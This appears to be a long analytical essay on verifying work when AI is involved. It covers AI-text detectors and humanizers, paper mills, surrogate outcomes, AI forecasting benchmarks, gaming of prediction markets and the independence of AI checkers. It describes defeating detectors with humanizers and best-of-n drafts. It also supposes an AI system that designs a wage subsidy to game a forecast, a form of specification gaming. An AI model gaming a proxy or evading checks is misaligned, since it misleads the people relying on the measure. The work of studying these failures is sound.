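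Some people run AI text through a "humanizer", software that rewrites it to get past detectors. Jabarian and Imas put all their AI texts through one called StealthGPT. Pangram still caught at least 95% of the texts in every category, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. A year later, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tried another humanizer, Undetectable AI, on AI-written versions of 642 scientific abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of the rewritten versions.

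| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI text missed (Epoch AI) | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| AI imitation of an author missed (Epoch AI) | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI text missed after StealthGPT (Jabarian and Imas) | 0–5% | 26–77% | 2–21% |
| AI text missed after Undetectable AI (Karr and colleagues) | 97–99% | 96% | not tested |

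Pangram has the best overall record, but how far it leads depends on the conditions. GPTZero is now about as good on plain text and on imitations. Pangram had a big advantage against StealthGPT in 2025, but not against Undetectable AI in 2026. The two humanizer tests used different texts and detector versions, so they do not show whether humanizers in general have overtaken detectors. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense, and a humanizer that garbles the science would be of little use to a cheat whose work someone will read closely.

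A cheat who can use the detector can also run best-of-n selection against it. If a detector misses 25% of scientific imitations and its errors on different drafts are unrelated, someone who generates ten drafts has a 94% chance that at least one will pass. In practice the errors are probably related, so the chance would be lower, but each extra draft takes seconds. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and recommend regular public audits of detectors, similar to stress tests for banks.

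Detectors can also flag honest people who use AI only to improve their wording. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash polish abstracts from 2013–15, before chatbots existed. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the polished versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of the polished versions. A researcher who used AI only to improve an abstract was far more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write it and then ran it through the humanizer. The polishing was fairly heavy, since Gemini was told to make the prose sound more human and to make at least some changes. When the organisers of a conference asked GPT-5.5 to correct spelling and grammar or lightly copy-edit, Pangram flagged none of the results, though they tried only ten passages.

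Pangram's chief executive also considers mixed text the detector's hardest case, according to EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text*. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of university applications, found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted low-confidence verdicts. Results can also depend on where a passage begins and ends. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram rated his 5,000-word essay entirely human but rated a 300-word section of it entirely AI.

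### Ground truth that ends in 2022

Nearly all tests of false positives use human writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because nobody can be sure who wrote later text. Developers may have trained the detectors on some of the same texts, so that a detector recognises a passage instead of judging it. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also have since begun to write like it. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15% of unaltered abstracts from 2023–25 (27% in theology and 2% in chemistry). They could not tell how many of those authors had used AI and how many wrote in a style that the detector associates with it.

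The best available evidence on false positives comes from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes ten journals. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted between 2021 and the third quarter of 2022, and it wrongly flagged 40 of them, or 0.22%. Submissions are confidential, so a detector is less likely to have been trained on them, although many were later published in a similar form.

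Current detectors do not seem to have a large bias against people who write in a second language without AI. If researchers outside English-speaking countries had written half of the AACR abstracts and received all 40 false flags, their false positive rate would still have been only 0.43%. In a test described by Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024. Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026), in *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, argue that second-language academic prose is at risk because it is often formal and predictable. Their simulated detector flagged between 38% and 62% of one author's manuscripts, but they did not test a commercial product. A second-language author who writes a paper alone and then asks a chatbot to fix the English may still be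 flagged.

To learn how detectors classify today's human writing, researchers will need new samples that are known to be human-written, for example from people who write under observation. Collecting these samples costs far more than downloading old blog posts.

### Screening in practice

In 2026 the position-paper track at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, an AI-text detector. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review. It asked for proof that another 123 complied with the rule.

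Pangram splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and scores the paper by the share it flags as machine-written. With these settings, 43% of submissions scored at least 90%. But a few machine-written sentences might be enough to get a long passage flagged, so the organisers switched to passages of about 100 words, and the figure fell to 13%. They accepted that this would miss more machine-written papers. All ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored at least 90% with the longer passages, but only seven did with the shorter ones.

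The organisers rejected the 77 papers that scored at least 90%. They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% and whose authors had other suspicious submissions, and 22 that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied using AI or had not declared it. As a control, they had tested 159 papers from a similar conference held before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. With a sample that small, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.9%, or up to 18 of the 969 papers wrongly flagged. At the rate AACR found, there would be about two.

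NeurIPS defends the policy in terms of who pays for checking. An author who submits unchecked AI text leaves reviewers to find out whether it makes sense. Authors who appealed therefore had to supply a version history showing that the ideas in the paper predated the AI's edits. Like the person who hands over the prime factors along with their product, the author supplies evidence that makes the work easier to check. (A determined cheat could have AI invent the earlier drafts as well, though that would take more trouble.)

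AACR has used detection mainly to monitor AI use. Evanko and Di Natale report that in 2024 the detector flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 5% of reviewers' comments. They could not distinguish text that AI had written from text it had translated or edited, which matters because authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have AI text in their papers. AACR requires authors to declare any use of AI, but fewer than 25% did, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). When AACR banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023, detections fell for one quarter and then started rising again.

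The number of peer reviews at ICLR has kept pace with submissions, but Pangram reports that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference were entirely AI-generated. The company did this analysis with its own product, but the same test found no such reviews from 2022. Part of the apparent growth in checking may therefore be AI output that itself needs to be checked.

### Paper mills

People were faking scientific papers on a large scale long before chatbots. Hospitals and universities often judge staff by how much they publish, and firms called paper mills help them meet that target without doing research. The mills sell fabricated or low-quality papers, or a place on the list of authors. In one survey of medical residents in southwest China, 47% said they had bought or sold papers, written them for others or let others write them.

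Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, estimated how fast the paper-mill trade is growing. They combined fraud experts' lists of suspected paper-mill products, which together contained 32,786 papers. The experts had mostly searched for features that unrelated papers should not share, such as the same images, near-identical passages or "tortured phrases", the odd synonyms that software produces when used to disguise copied text. The researchers then compared the yearly number of suspected papers with the numbers of retracted papers, papers criticised on the website PubPeer, and all papers. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(6/T) in six years.

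| | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill papers | 1.5 years | 16 times |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5 times |
| Papers criticised on PubPeer | 3.6 years | 3.2 times |
| All papers | 15 years | 1.3 times |

If these rates held for six years, the number of suspected papers per retraction would grow by a factor of 4.5, and suspected papers' share of all papers would grow by a factor of 12. A field that began with 100 suspected papers and 100 retractions a year would end with 1,600 suspected papers and about 350 retractions a year. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the growth of a gamed target and that of efforts to correct it, and it shows the correction growing more slowly.

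The comparison depends on lists that include only the fraud somebody has reported. Experts search some fields, such as cancer biology, much harder than others, and they have no agreed definition of a paper mill. Growth in the lists could also partly reflect better detection. If experts found 1% of paper-mill products at the start of the six years and 4% at the end, a 16-fold rise in suspected papers would mean only a fourfold rise in actual ones. The true doubling time would then be three years, about the same as for retractions. Delays in detection have the opposite effect and make growth look slower, since experts have had less time to find the newest fakes. Richardson and colleagues accept that the amount of systematic fraud may always have been large. Journals had retracted only 29% of the suspected papers that the researchers could trace in a large index of publications.

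Other estimates vary widely. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites a range of 2% to 46% for the share of manuscripts submitted to journals between 2019 and 2021 that came from paper mills. *Fake publications in biomedical science* estimates that about 107,800 biomedical articles in 2023 were fake, which is 5.8% of the total and 19 times the number of retractions in the field.

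AI has begun to widen the search for fraudulent papers. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products, then used it to screen cancer research from 1999 to 2024. It flagged more than 250,000 of 2.6 million papers, according to ecancer's *New tool exposes scale of fake research flooding cancer science* (2026). Biocompare's *Machine Learning Tool Exposes Paper Mill Activity in Cancer Research* reports that the flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to over 16% in 2022, and that three journals are trying the tool on new submissions.

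The flags are not proof of fraud. If mills produced almost nothing in the early 2000s, the false positive rate for papers of that time was about 1% at most. But honest authors may since have come to write more like the mills, especially in crowded fields where many papers follow the same template. Even so, no team of people could have read 2.6 million abstracts, so AI clearly extended what people can check. Mills can respond by having a chatbot write abstracts in a different style.

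Businesses that sell publication have adapted to other checks before. Richardson and colleagues tracked ARDA, an Indian business that advertises guaranteed publication in a list of journals. Scopus, a major index of research, included 39 of the journals on ARDA's 2020 list and later expelled a third of them, compared with 0.5% of its journals in general. ARDA dropped expelled journals and added new ones, and its list grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024.

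Some of the editors who were supposed to check papers were also compromised, and a better detector does little good if the editor who receives its warning is working with the authors. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues flagged 45 editors. Each had either accepted far more papers that were later retracted or criticised than chance would explain, or had other flagged editors handle their own papers unusually often. They made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its papers but 30% of those it retracted. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

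### Authorship, data and truth

There are three separate questions to ask about a paper: whether a person wrote it, whether its data are real and whether its conclusion is true. Detectors have become much better at telling whether a person wrote it, but patients depend on the conclusion being true.

People can write fraudulent papers without AI. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an account by a journal's editor-in-chief, paper mills used to employ people with PhDs to write their articles. Richardson and colleagues mapped 2,213 papers linked by duplicated images, so at least some of the experiments cannot have happened as described. About 98% of these papers appeared before 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so even a perfect detector of chatbot text would not have flagged them.

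Conversely, a scientist with sound data may have a chatbot draft the paper because English is difficult or time is short. A detector may correctly flag the draft as machine-written, but a journal would be wrong to treat the flag as evidence of fraud. There is some connection between AI text and poor work. AACR's editors rejected manuscripts with AI text before peer review substantially more often than others, and *An analysis of AI generated content*, which applied the NeurIPS method to a research workshop, found that the workshop's best papers were still mostly human-written. But AI text is only a proxy for poor work, and it will become a worse one as careful researchers use AI more.

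Real data can also produce false findings. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* describes paper mills that download public databases, run a standard analysis and have AI write the rest. A mill that tests enough unrelated pairs of variables in a genuine health survey will find some "significant" links by chance, and it can sell each one as a paper in which every number could be correct.

### Checking images and data

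Tools that examine a paper's evidence come closer to what readers need to know. Between January 2021 and May 2022, AACR used a commercial AI tool, Proofig, to look for duplicated images in papers it was about to accept. Evanko reports in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* that the tool found real duplications in 195 of 1,367 papers, or 14%. Most were innocent by the authors' account, as 63% of the queries concerned mistakes and 28% concerned images repeated on purpose to present results. AACR had nearly all of the papers corrected before publication, and five were withdrawn or rejected.

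In a trial on 27 manuscripts, editors using the tool found 11 duplications and took an average of 4.4 minutes per manuscript, compared with five duplications and eight minutes by hand. The comparison somewhat overstates the tool's advantage, because the editors had already studied the same manuscripts by hand. Still, this is the kind of check optimists have in mind, since it takes under five minutes and mostly helps honest authors fix their mistakes.

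AACR's check compared images within a single manuscript, so it is weaker against paper mills, which often reuse an image in papers with no authors in common. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* traces shared image content across many papers, which can expose a whole batch at once. Neither method would catch a fake image that AI had generated from scratch, because such an image would duplicate nothing.

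Fabricated data poses the same difficulty. People who invent data by hand tend to leave patterns that a statistician can spot. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* warns that AI trained on public datasets can now produce data that meets the expected statistical standards without any experiment. Journals may then have to check where data came from, for instance by requiring the original instrument files or confirmation from the hospital that treated the patients. Someone usually has to repeat a study to find out whether its result is true, and AI cannot shorten the time that cells take to grow or patients take to recover.

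Journals and universities also have reasons not to look too hard for fraud, since a retraction embarrasses the journal and a university that investigates may lose a productive researcher. Richardson and colleagues therefore propose that separate bodies without these conflicts of interest detect, investigate and punish fraud. The same remedy worked for China's air monitors, whose readings became more accurate once local officials no longer reported on themselves.

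## Forecasts and prediction markets in place of delayed outcomes

A health policy that takes 20 years to show its effects can't be checked now against existing data, as a journal can check a paper. The usual solution is to judge the policy by a good forecast of those effects. AI has made forecasts much easier to get, and on questions that resolve within a few months, the best systems now match the best human forecasters. It is harder to learn whether a forecast about 2046 is as reliable.

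### Early measurements as surrogates

A surrogate is an early measurement used to estimate the effect of an action on a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for instance, use the size of a tumour to estimate a drug's effect on survival. A single surrogate usually misses something, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method needs an experiment that shows how a programme changes the early measures, and separate records of people whose later lives are already known. The records supply a weight for each early measure. In the simplest version,

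estimated late effect = sum of (effect on each early measure × its weight).

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra point in mathematics is associated with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

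The key assumption is that the action affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Pupils with the same test scores should be equally likely to graduate whether or not they were in a small class. This could easily be false, since small classes may also build social skills that tests do not measure. The records must also come from comparable people. A World Bank blog post, for example, expresses doubt that Mexican employment records could be used to predict the later effects of a training programme in Guatemala from its early results.

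Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The effect was larger early on and then faded, so carrying forward the average from the first six quarters would have given an estimate of 11.7 points. The surrogate index used the same six quarters, with weights from three other Californian sites, and gave an estimate of 6.1 points.

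Using the six-quarter index would have saved seven and a half years. But an index based on one quarter would have put the effect at 1.1 points, and researchers needed the full nine years of data to show that six quarters were enough. A statistical test also indicated that the Riverside participants were not comparable to the others. Without the key assumption, the six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have already matched long-term results.

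*Estimating long-term treatment effects* tested the method on nine long-running trials in developing countries. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and its standard errors were about half as large as those from the real long-term data. These smaller standard errors can mislead because they don't account for the chance that the key assumption is false.

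### A programme that aims at the surrogate

Suppose that in past records each extra percentage point of employment over the first six quarters goes with an extra half point over nine years. A government starts funding whichever programme has the highest forecast, and an AI system searches for designs that raise this forecast. The system proposes paying employers to keep trainees for exactly six quarters, and all of these jobs end when the subsidy does.

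| Programme | Effect on employment, first six quarters | Forecast effect over nine years | Actual effect over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +12 points | +6 points | +6 points |
| Wage subsidy | +20 points | +10 points | +3.3 points |

The actual effect of the subsidy is 20 × 6/36 = 3.3 points, so the government would choose the programme that does about half as much good. In the old records, people who had worked for 18 months usually had skills that kept them in work. The subsidized trainees have the same work record without the skills, so early employment no longer captures everything that matters about the programme. Employment in the seventh quarter would reveal the problem, provided nobody had told the designers that it would be used to judge the programme.

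Technology companies face this problem because they run thousands of short experiments a year but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities had learned. One participant said that use of an app after seven days predicted use after 60 days. A team can then raise the seven-day figure by sending users a notification every seven days, but the figure then no longer predicts use after 60 days.

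Short experiments usually predict long-term results well when nobody is gaming the measure. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. Facebook stopped filtering clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Optimizing for quick gains in activity would favor this kind of change.

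Optimizing for a surrogate sometimes works. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a company targeted customers using a surrogate index of 18-month revenue. This worked about as well as targeting based on the actual 18-month results, though Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power. Targeting based directly on revenue in the first six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach.

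### How good AI forecasters are

A surrogate index needs past cases of the same kind, so a new sort of policy calls for judgement. The best human judges have been superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI systems and superforecasters, converts this to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100.

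Half of ForecastBench's overall score comes from "market" questions, which are taken from forecasting platforms, and half from "dataset" questions, such as whether a share price will rise. In April 2026 superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8 (Good Judgment, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July several systems were statistically level with superforecasters overall, and one from Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. The institute had earlier extrapolated that parity would come in November (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*).

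Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores date from 2024, when its forecasters answered different questions, under time pressure and without working in teams. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professionals and AI bots the same live questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the best bots trailed by 0.26 points in the summer of 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

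Together these results show that AI now forecasts about as well as top human forecasters on short questions. The practical gain is large. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that most decisions never got a forecast of this quality because a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

### What the scores can hide

Waiting for events takes time, so developers often test a forecaster on past events and try to keep the answers from it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the answers leak. Suppose a test includes a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been settled before 2026. Search engines also leak later information, as when a search for "wuhan"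 limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

Live questions prevent these leaks, but a system can still copy human forecasts. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the market's forecasts, the model's answers had a 0.994 correlation with them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price they were given. The superforecasters had not done so either, so this does not show that people are better than AI systems. But it means that part of the measured skill depends on markets where people have already done the forecasting, and a new local policy will have no such market.

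A contest can also reward boldness over accuracy. If many questions depend on one election, a forecaster who treats a coin-flip result as certain will do very well half the time and badly otherwise, so an honest forecaster will rarely finish first. Choosing the winner from a large field therefore selects partly for lucky bets, much like best-of-n selection. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods.

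The average Brier score, where lower is better, also gives little credit for foreseeing rare events. Suppose 50 questions have a 50% chance of resolving yes and another 50 have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but says 50% on the rest averages 0.125. A second forecaster who says 5% on every rare event but scores 0.15 on the other questions averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. The first forecaster could still be far more valuable to a government worried about epidemics or financial crises.

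### A mistake that nearly everyone made

Forecasters who are accurate on ordinary questions have not been as accurate about the speed of AI progress. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the total had passed that by July. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

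The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd judges that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem by September 2026. According to Alexander, as late as that summer, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of such a solution within the year at only 5%.

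The forecasters' methods may still be useful despite these errors. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by now, and a single trend moving faster than expected could have caused nearly all the misses. The errors are still worrying because almost everyone erred in the same direction, and averaging forecasts only cancels errors that point in different directions. AI forecasters built on similar models could also share such errors.

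### Betting on the effects of a policy

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a chance of about 40%. A conditional market refunds all trades unless some other event happens first. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to govern, a system called futarchy. People would agree on a measure of welfare, traders would bet on its level under each policy, and the government would adopt the policy with the highest price. The measure of welfare would then become a target, with the usual problems, and the prices also present a difficulty.

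Suppose a city might adopt a jobs programme that would raise its chance of meeting an employment target by 5 percentage points, whatever the state of its finances. The mayor knows whether the city's finances are healthy or poor. Traders think each is equally likely, and they know that the mayor is more likely to adopt the programme if the finances are poor.

| | Healthy finances | Poor finances |
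|---|---|---|
| Chance that the city adopts the programme | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of meeting the target with it | 75% | 35% |
| Chance of meeting the target without it | 70% | 30% |

If the city adopts the programme, its finances are probably poor, so the contract is worth 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 35 = 43 cents. If it does not, the contract is worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 cents. The prices are perfectly accurate forecasts, but they make a helpful programme appear to lower the chance by 19 points. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same argument using a market on nuclear war, where the price conditional on an election result partly reflects who rules North Korea.

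Hanson warned in 2013 that prices could be distorted when decision makers know things that traders do not. Letting prices make the decision takes the mayor's private knowledge out of it, but *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that prices can still be distorted. For example, an operator might run markets on two coins, flip only the coin with the higher price, and refund the bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, and other traders may discover which before the market closes. A contract on A at 60 cents has no expected profit. A contract on B at 60 cents is worth buying, because if traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund. Traders will therefore pay more for B, even though it is less likely to land heads.

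A commenter replied that the refund protects buyers only if their own bids do not cause B to be flipped. If everyone bid B up before anyone had learned about it, they would lose money 41% of the time, so others would sell. On this view, the prices of unlikely options are unreliable, but the best option may still get the highest price. Hanson maintains that traders will settle on whichever estimate wins bets, and that decisions should use that estimate. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* reaches the moderate conclusion, which seems right, that people should run more of these markets and treat the prices like any other correlation.

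### Randomizing some decisions

The most direct fix is to leave some decisions to chance. If a coin flip decided whether the city adopted the programme, adoption would be unrelated to the city's finances. The prices would then be 55 and 50 cents, and the difference would equal the true effect.

The city can usually pick the option with the best forecast instead of flipping a coin every time. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a rule that does this but gives every option some chance of being picked, and adjusts the payoffs to match those chances. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the idea to forecasts of whether scientific studies will replicate. If researchers repeat a random 5% of the studies, they multiply the payoffs on those by 20, so traders have as much reason to be careful as if every study were repeated.

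If one policy would save 100 lives and the other 80, picking the worse one 5% of the time means one fewer life saved per decision on average. That is a reasonable loss to accept for reliable forecasts when choosing between two training schemes, but few people would accept it for a decision about war. Traders also may not bother to research bets that usually end in a refund.

AI can also forecast many combinations of circumstances that nobody would pay people to consider. In the city example, a system could estimate the four chances in the lower half of the table and find the 5-point effect within each column. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances would produce 1,024 combinations, which software can handle. But this approach works only if someone thinks to include the city's finances. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they also did significantly worse on conditional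 questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems still trailed top superforecasters.

Nobody can score such a forecast directly, because the city either adopts the programme or does not, and only one of the two outcomes can be observed. The institute is therefore testing AI on the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. Success in the game would be encouraging, although a real city is much harder to predict.

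### Manipulating the decision

In an ordinary prediction market, people who push the price away from the truth lose money to those who correct it. Refunding bets on policies that aren't chosen weakens this protection. Suppose policy A has an 80% chance of success and trades at 79 cents, while policy B has a 70% chance and trades at 30 cents. A trader who knows the true chances can gain almost nothing from A. But the trader could buy B at an average of 50 cents, driving its price up to 70, and sell A until its price falls below B's. If nobody corrects A in time, the government picks B, the trader's bets on A are refunded, and each contract on B brings an expected profit of 20 cents. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain decision markets, even someone with no stake in the policy can profit by causing a worse choice.

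People with a stake have more reason to try to manipulate the price. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a project's proposer can raise its conditional price without making the project more valuable. The suggested defences include having reviewers screen proposals by hand, so these markets still need some of the human checking they were meant to replace.

### Questions that nobody can settle

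Some questions never resolve, such as whether a reform that nobody adopted would have worked. A self-resolving market scores forecasters on these questions by comparing their answers with one another. It might pay each forecaster according to how close their answer is to a later forecaster's.

Forecasters then gain more from agreeing with the next person than from being honest, unless they expect good evidence to persuade others. Suppose a forecaster believes that a reform had a 30% chance of success but expects the next person to say 60%. Under a squared-error rule, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.09 for answering 30% and none for answering 60%. Answering 30% is better only if the forecaster expects the next person to see that answer, infer that there was evidence behind it and move towards it. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that such markets need a common prior, meaning that everyone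 would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. People who disagree about how schools or economies work do not meet that condition. Even when forecasters do meet it, the method can only reveal what they collectively believe, and it does not penalize a mistake that they all share.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can also alter the result. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) expresses this by adding the market price p to the causes of the outcome O:

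O = f(X, p, ε),

where X stands for the underlying conditions and ε for chance. If people react to the price, a change in p changes O.

Suppose a school gives more help to pupils with a higher forecast risk of dropping out, so that a pupil with a forecast risk of p has an actual risk of 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60% brings enough help to reduce the risk to 30%, so the forecast looks far too high. Only a forecast of 40% is accurate, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would therefore learn to forecast 40%, and more pupils would drop out than if it had forecast 60%.

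*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends forecasting the result of each possible response instead, as climate scientists do when they predict temperatures under different levels of pollution. The forecaster might say that the pupil has a 60% risk without extra help and a 20% risk with it. The school can act on both numbers without making either wrong, as long as the forecast affects the pupil only through the help the school gives. That condition would fail if the pupil read the forecast and became discouraged.

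### From short questions to long ones

ForecastBench's questions cover periods from a week to ten years, but those that have resolved are mostly the shortest. Forecasters with equally good records on these questions could differ greatly in accuracy over 20 years. For example, a forecaster might rely on a rule about how the economy works that has a 1% chance each month of ceasing to be true. The rule would hold for 99% of one-month questions but have only a 9% chance of lasting 20 years. If the monthly chance were 0.1%, the rule would have a 79% chance of lasting that long. A hundred one-month questions would hardly distinguish the two cases, since the expected number of failures is one in the first and 0.1 in the second.

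Habits that help forecasters win short contests may even make their long-range forecasts worse. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of assuming that things will change more slowly than expected, which is often right about next month but may be wrong about the next decade. Forecasters correct bad habits by seeing results, but someone who began making 20-year forecasts today would not get a first score until 2046. Testing an AI system on the past would not easily solve this, because the system would need to know nothing that happened after 2006, and nearly all of the leaks Paleka and colleagues describe would get worse.

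When a decision cannot wait for the delayed result, a forecast can stand in for it, and will often be better than officials' unaided judgement. It can also show which early signs are worth watching. But a forecast cannot reveal mistakes as the actual result can, especially once AI systems search for the policies with the best forecasts, because that search favours policies the forecaster has overrated. According to Sigerson and colleagues, even companies that run tens of thousands of short experiments a year have found that nothing replaces a well-run long one, and that a few long ones are usually worth their cost. A government could adopt a 20-year policy based on a forecast, introduce it first in randomly chosen districts, and set aside money to check in 2046 whether the forecast was right.

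## Whether an AI check on AI is independent

A government that adopts thousands of AI-designed programmes cannot have a person check each one, so other AI systems will probably do most of the checking. Their checks help only to the extent that they catch what the first system gets wrong. Researchers already use AI this way. In the rubric experiments, a panel of three AI models caught the weak grader's mistakes, and Anthropic had Claude classify answers from interviews that Claude had conducted.

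Checks can be independent in their errors, their data or their incentives. Two checks have independent errors if the second is no more likely to miss a failure that the first missed than one that the first caught. Their data are independent if they come from separate sources, as with police records and the household survey in England and Wales. Incentives are independent if the checker gains nothing from a favourable result. One kind of independence does not guarantee the others. A company that uses its own model to check a rival's AI system might be eager to find faults but still miss many of them, because both models learned from much the same text.

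### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of failures. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that miss exactly the same failures, the share that both miss is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

At ρ = 0.6 this comes to 6.4%, so the second check catches only 36% of the failures the first one missed, instead of 90%.

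Adding more checks of the same kind will not catch failures that none of them can detect. In the table, each check alone misses 10% of failures. The last column assumes that none of the checks can detect a particular 5% of failures, and that their errors on the rest are independent.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if errors are independent | Missed by all, if 5% of failures are invisible |
|---|---|---|
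| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

Adding a different kind of check helps much more than adding another AI check. Suppose a physical inspection also misses 10% of failures, but its errors are independent of the AI checks' errors. Adding it to two AI checks cuts the share of failures missed from 5.3% to about 0.5%, whereas adding a hundred more AI checks would cut it only to 5%.

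### Programs that failed together

Safety engineers faced the question of whether a check is independent long before language models existed. They had begun to use N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Some also argued that if two programs agreed on a test, nobody needed to work out the right answer. Both ideas assumed that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input.

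*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran them all on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

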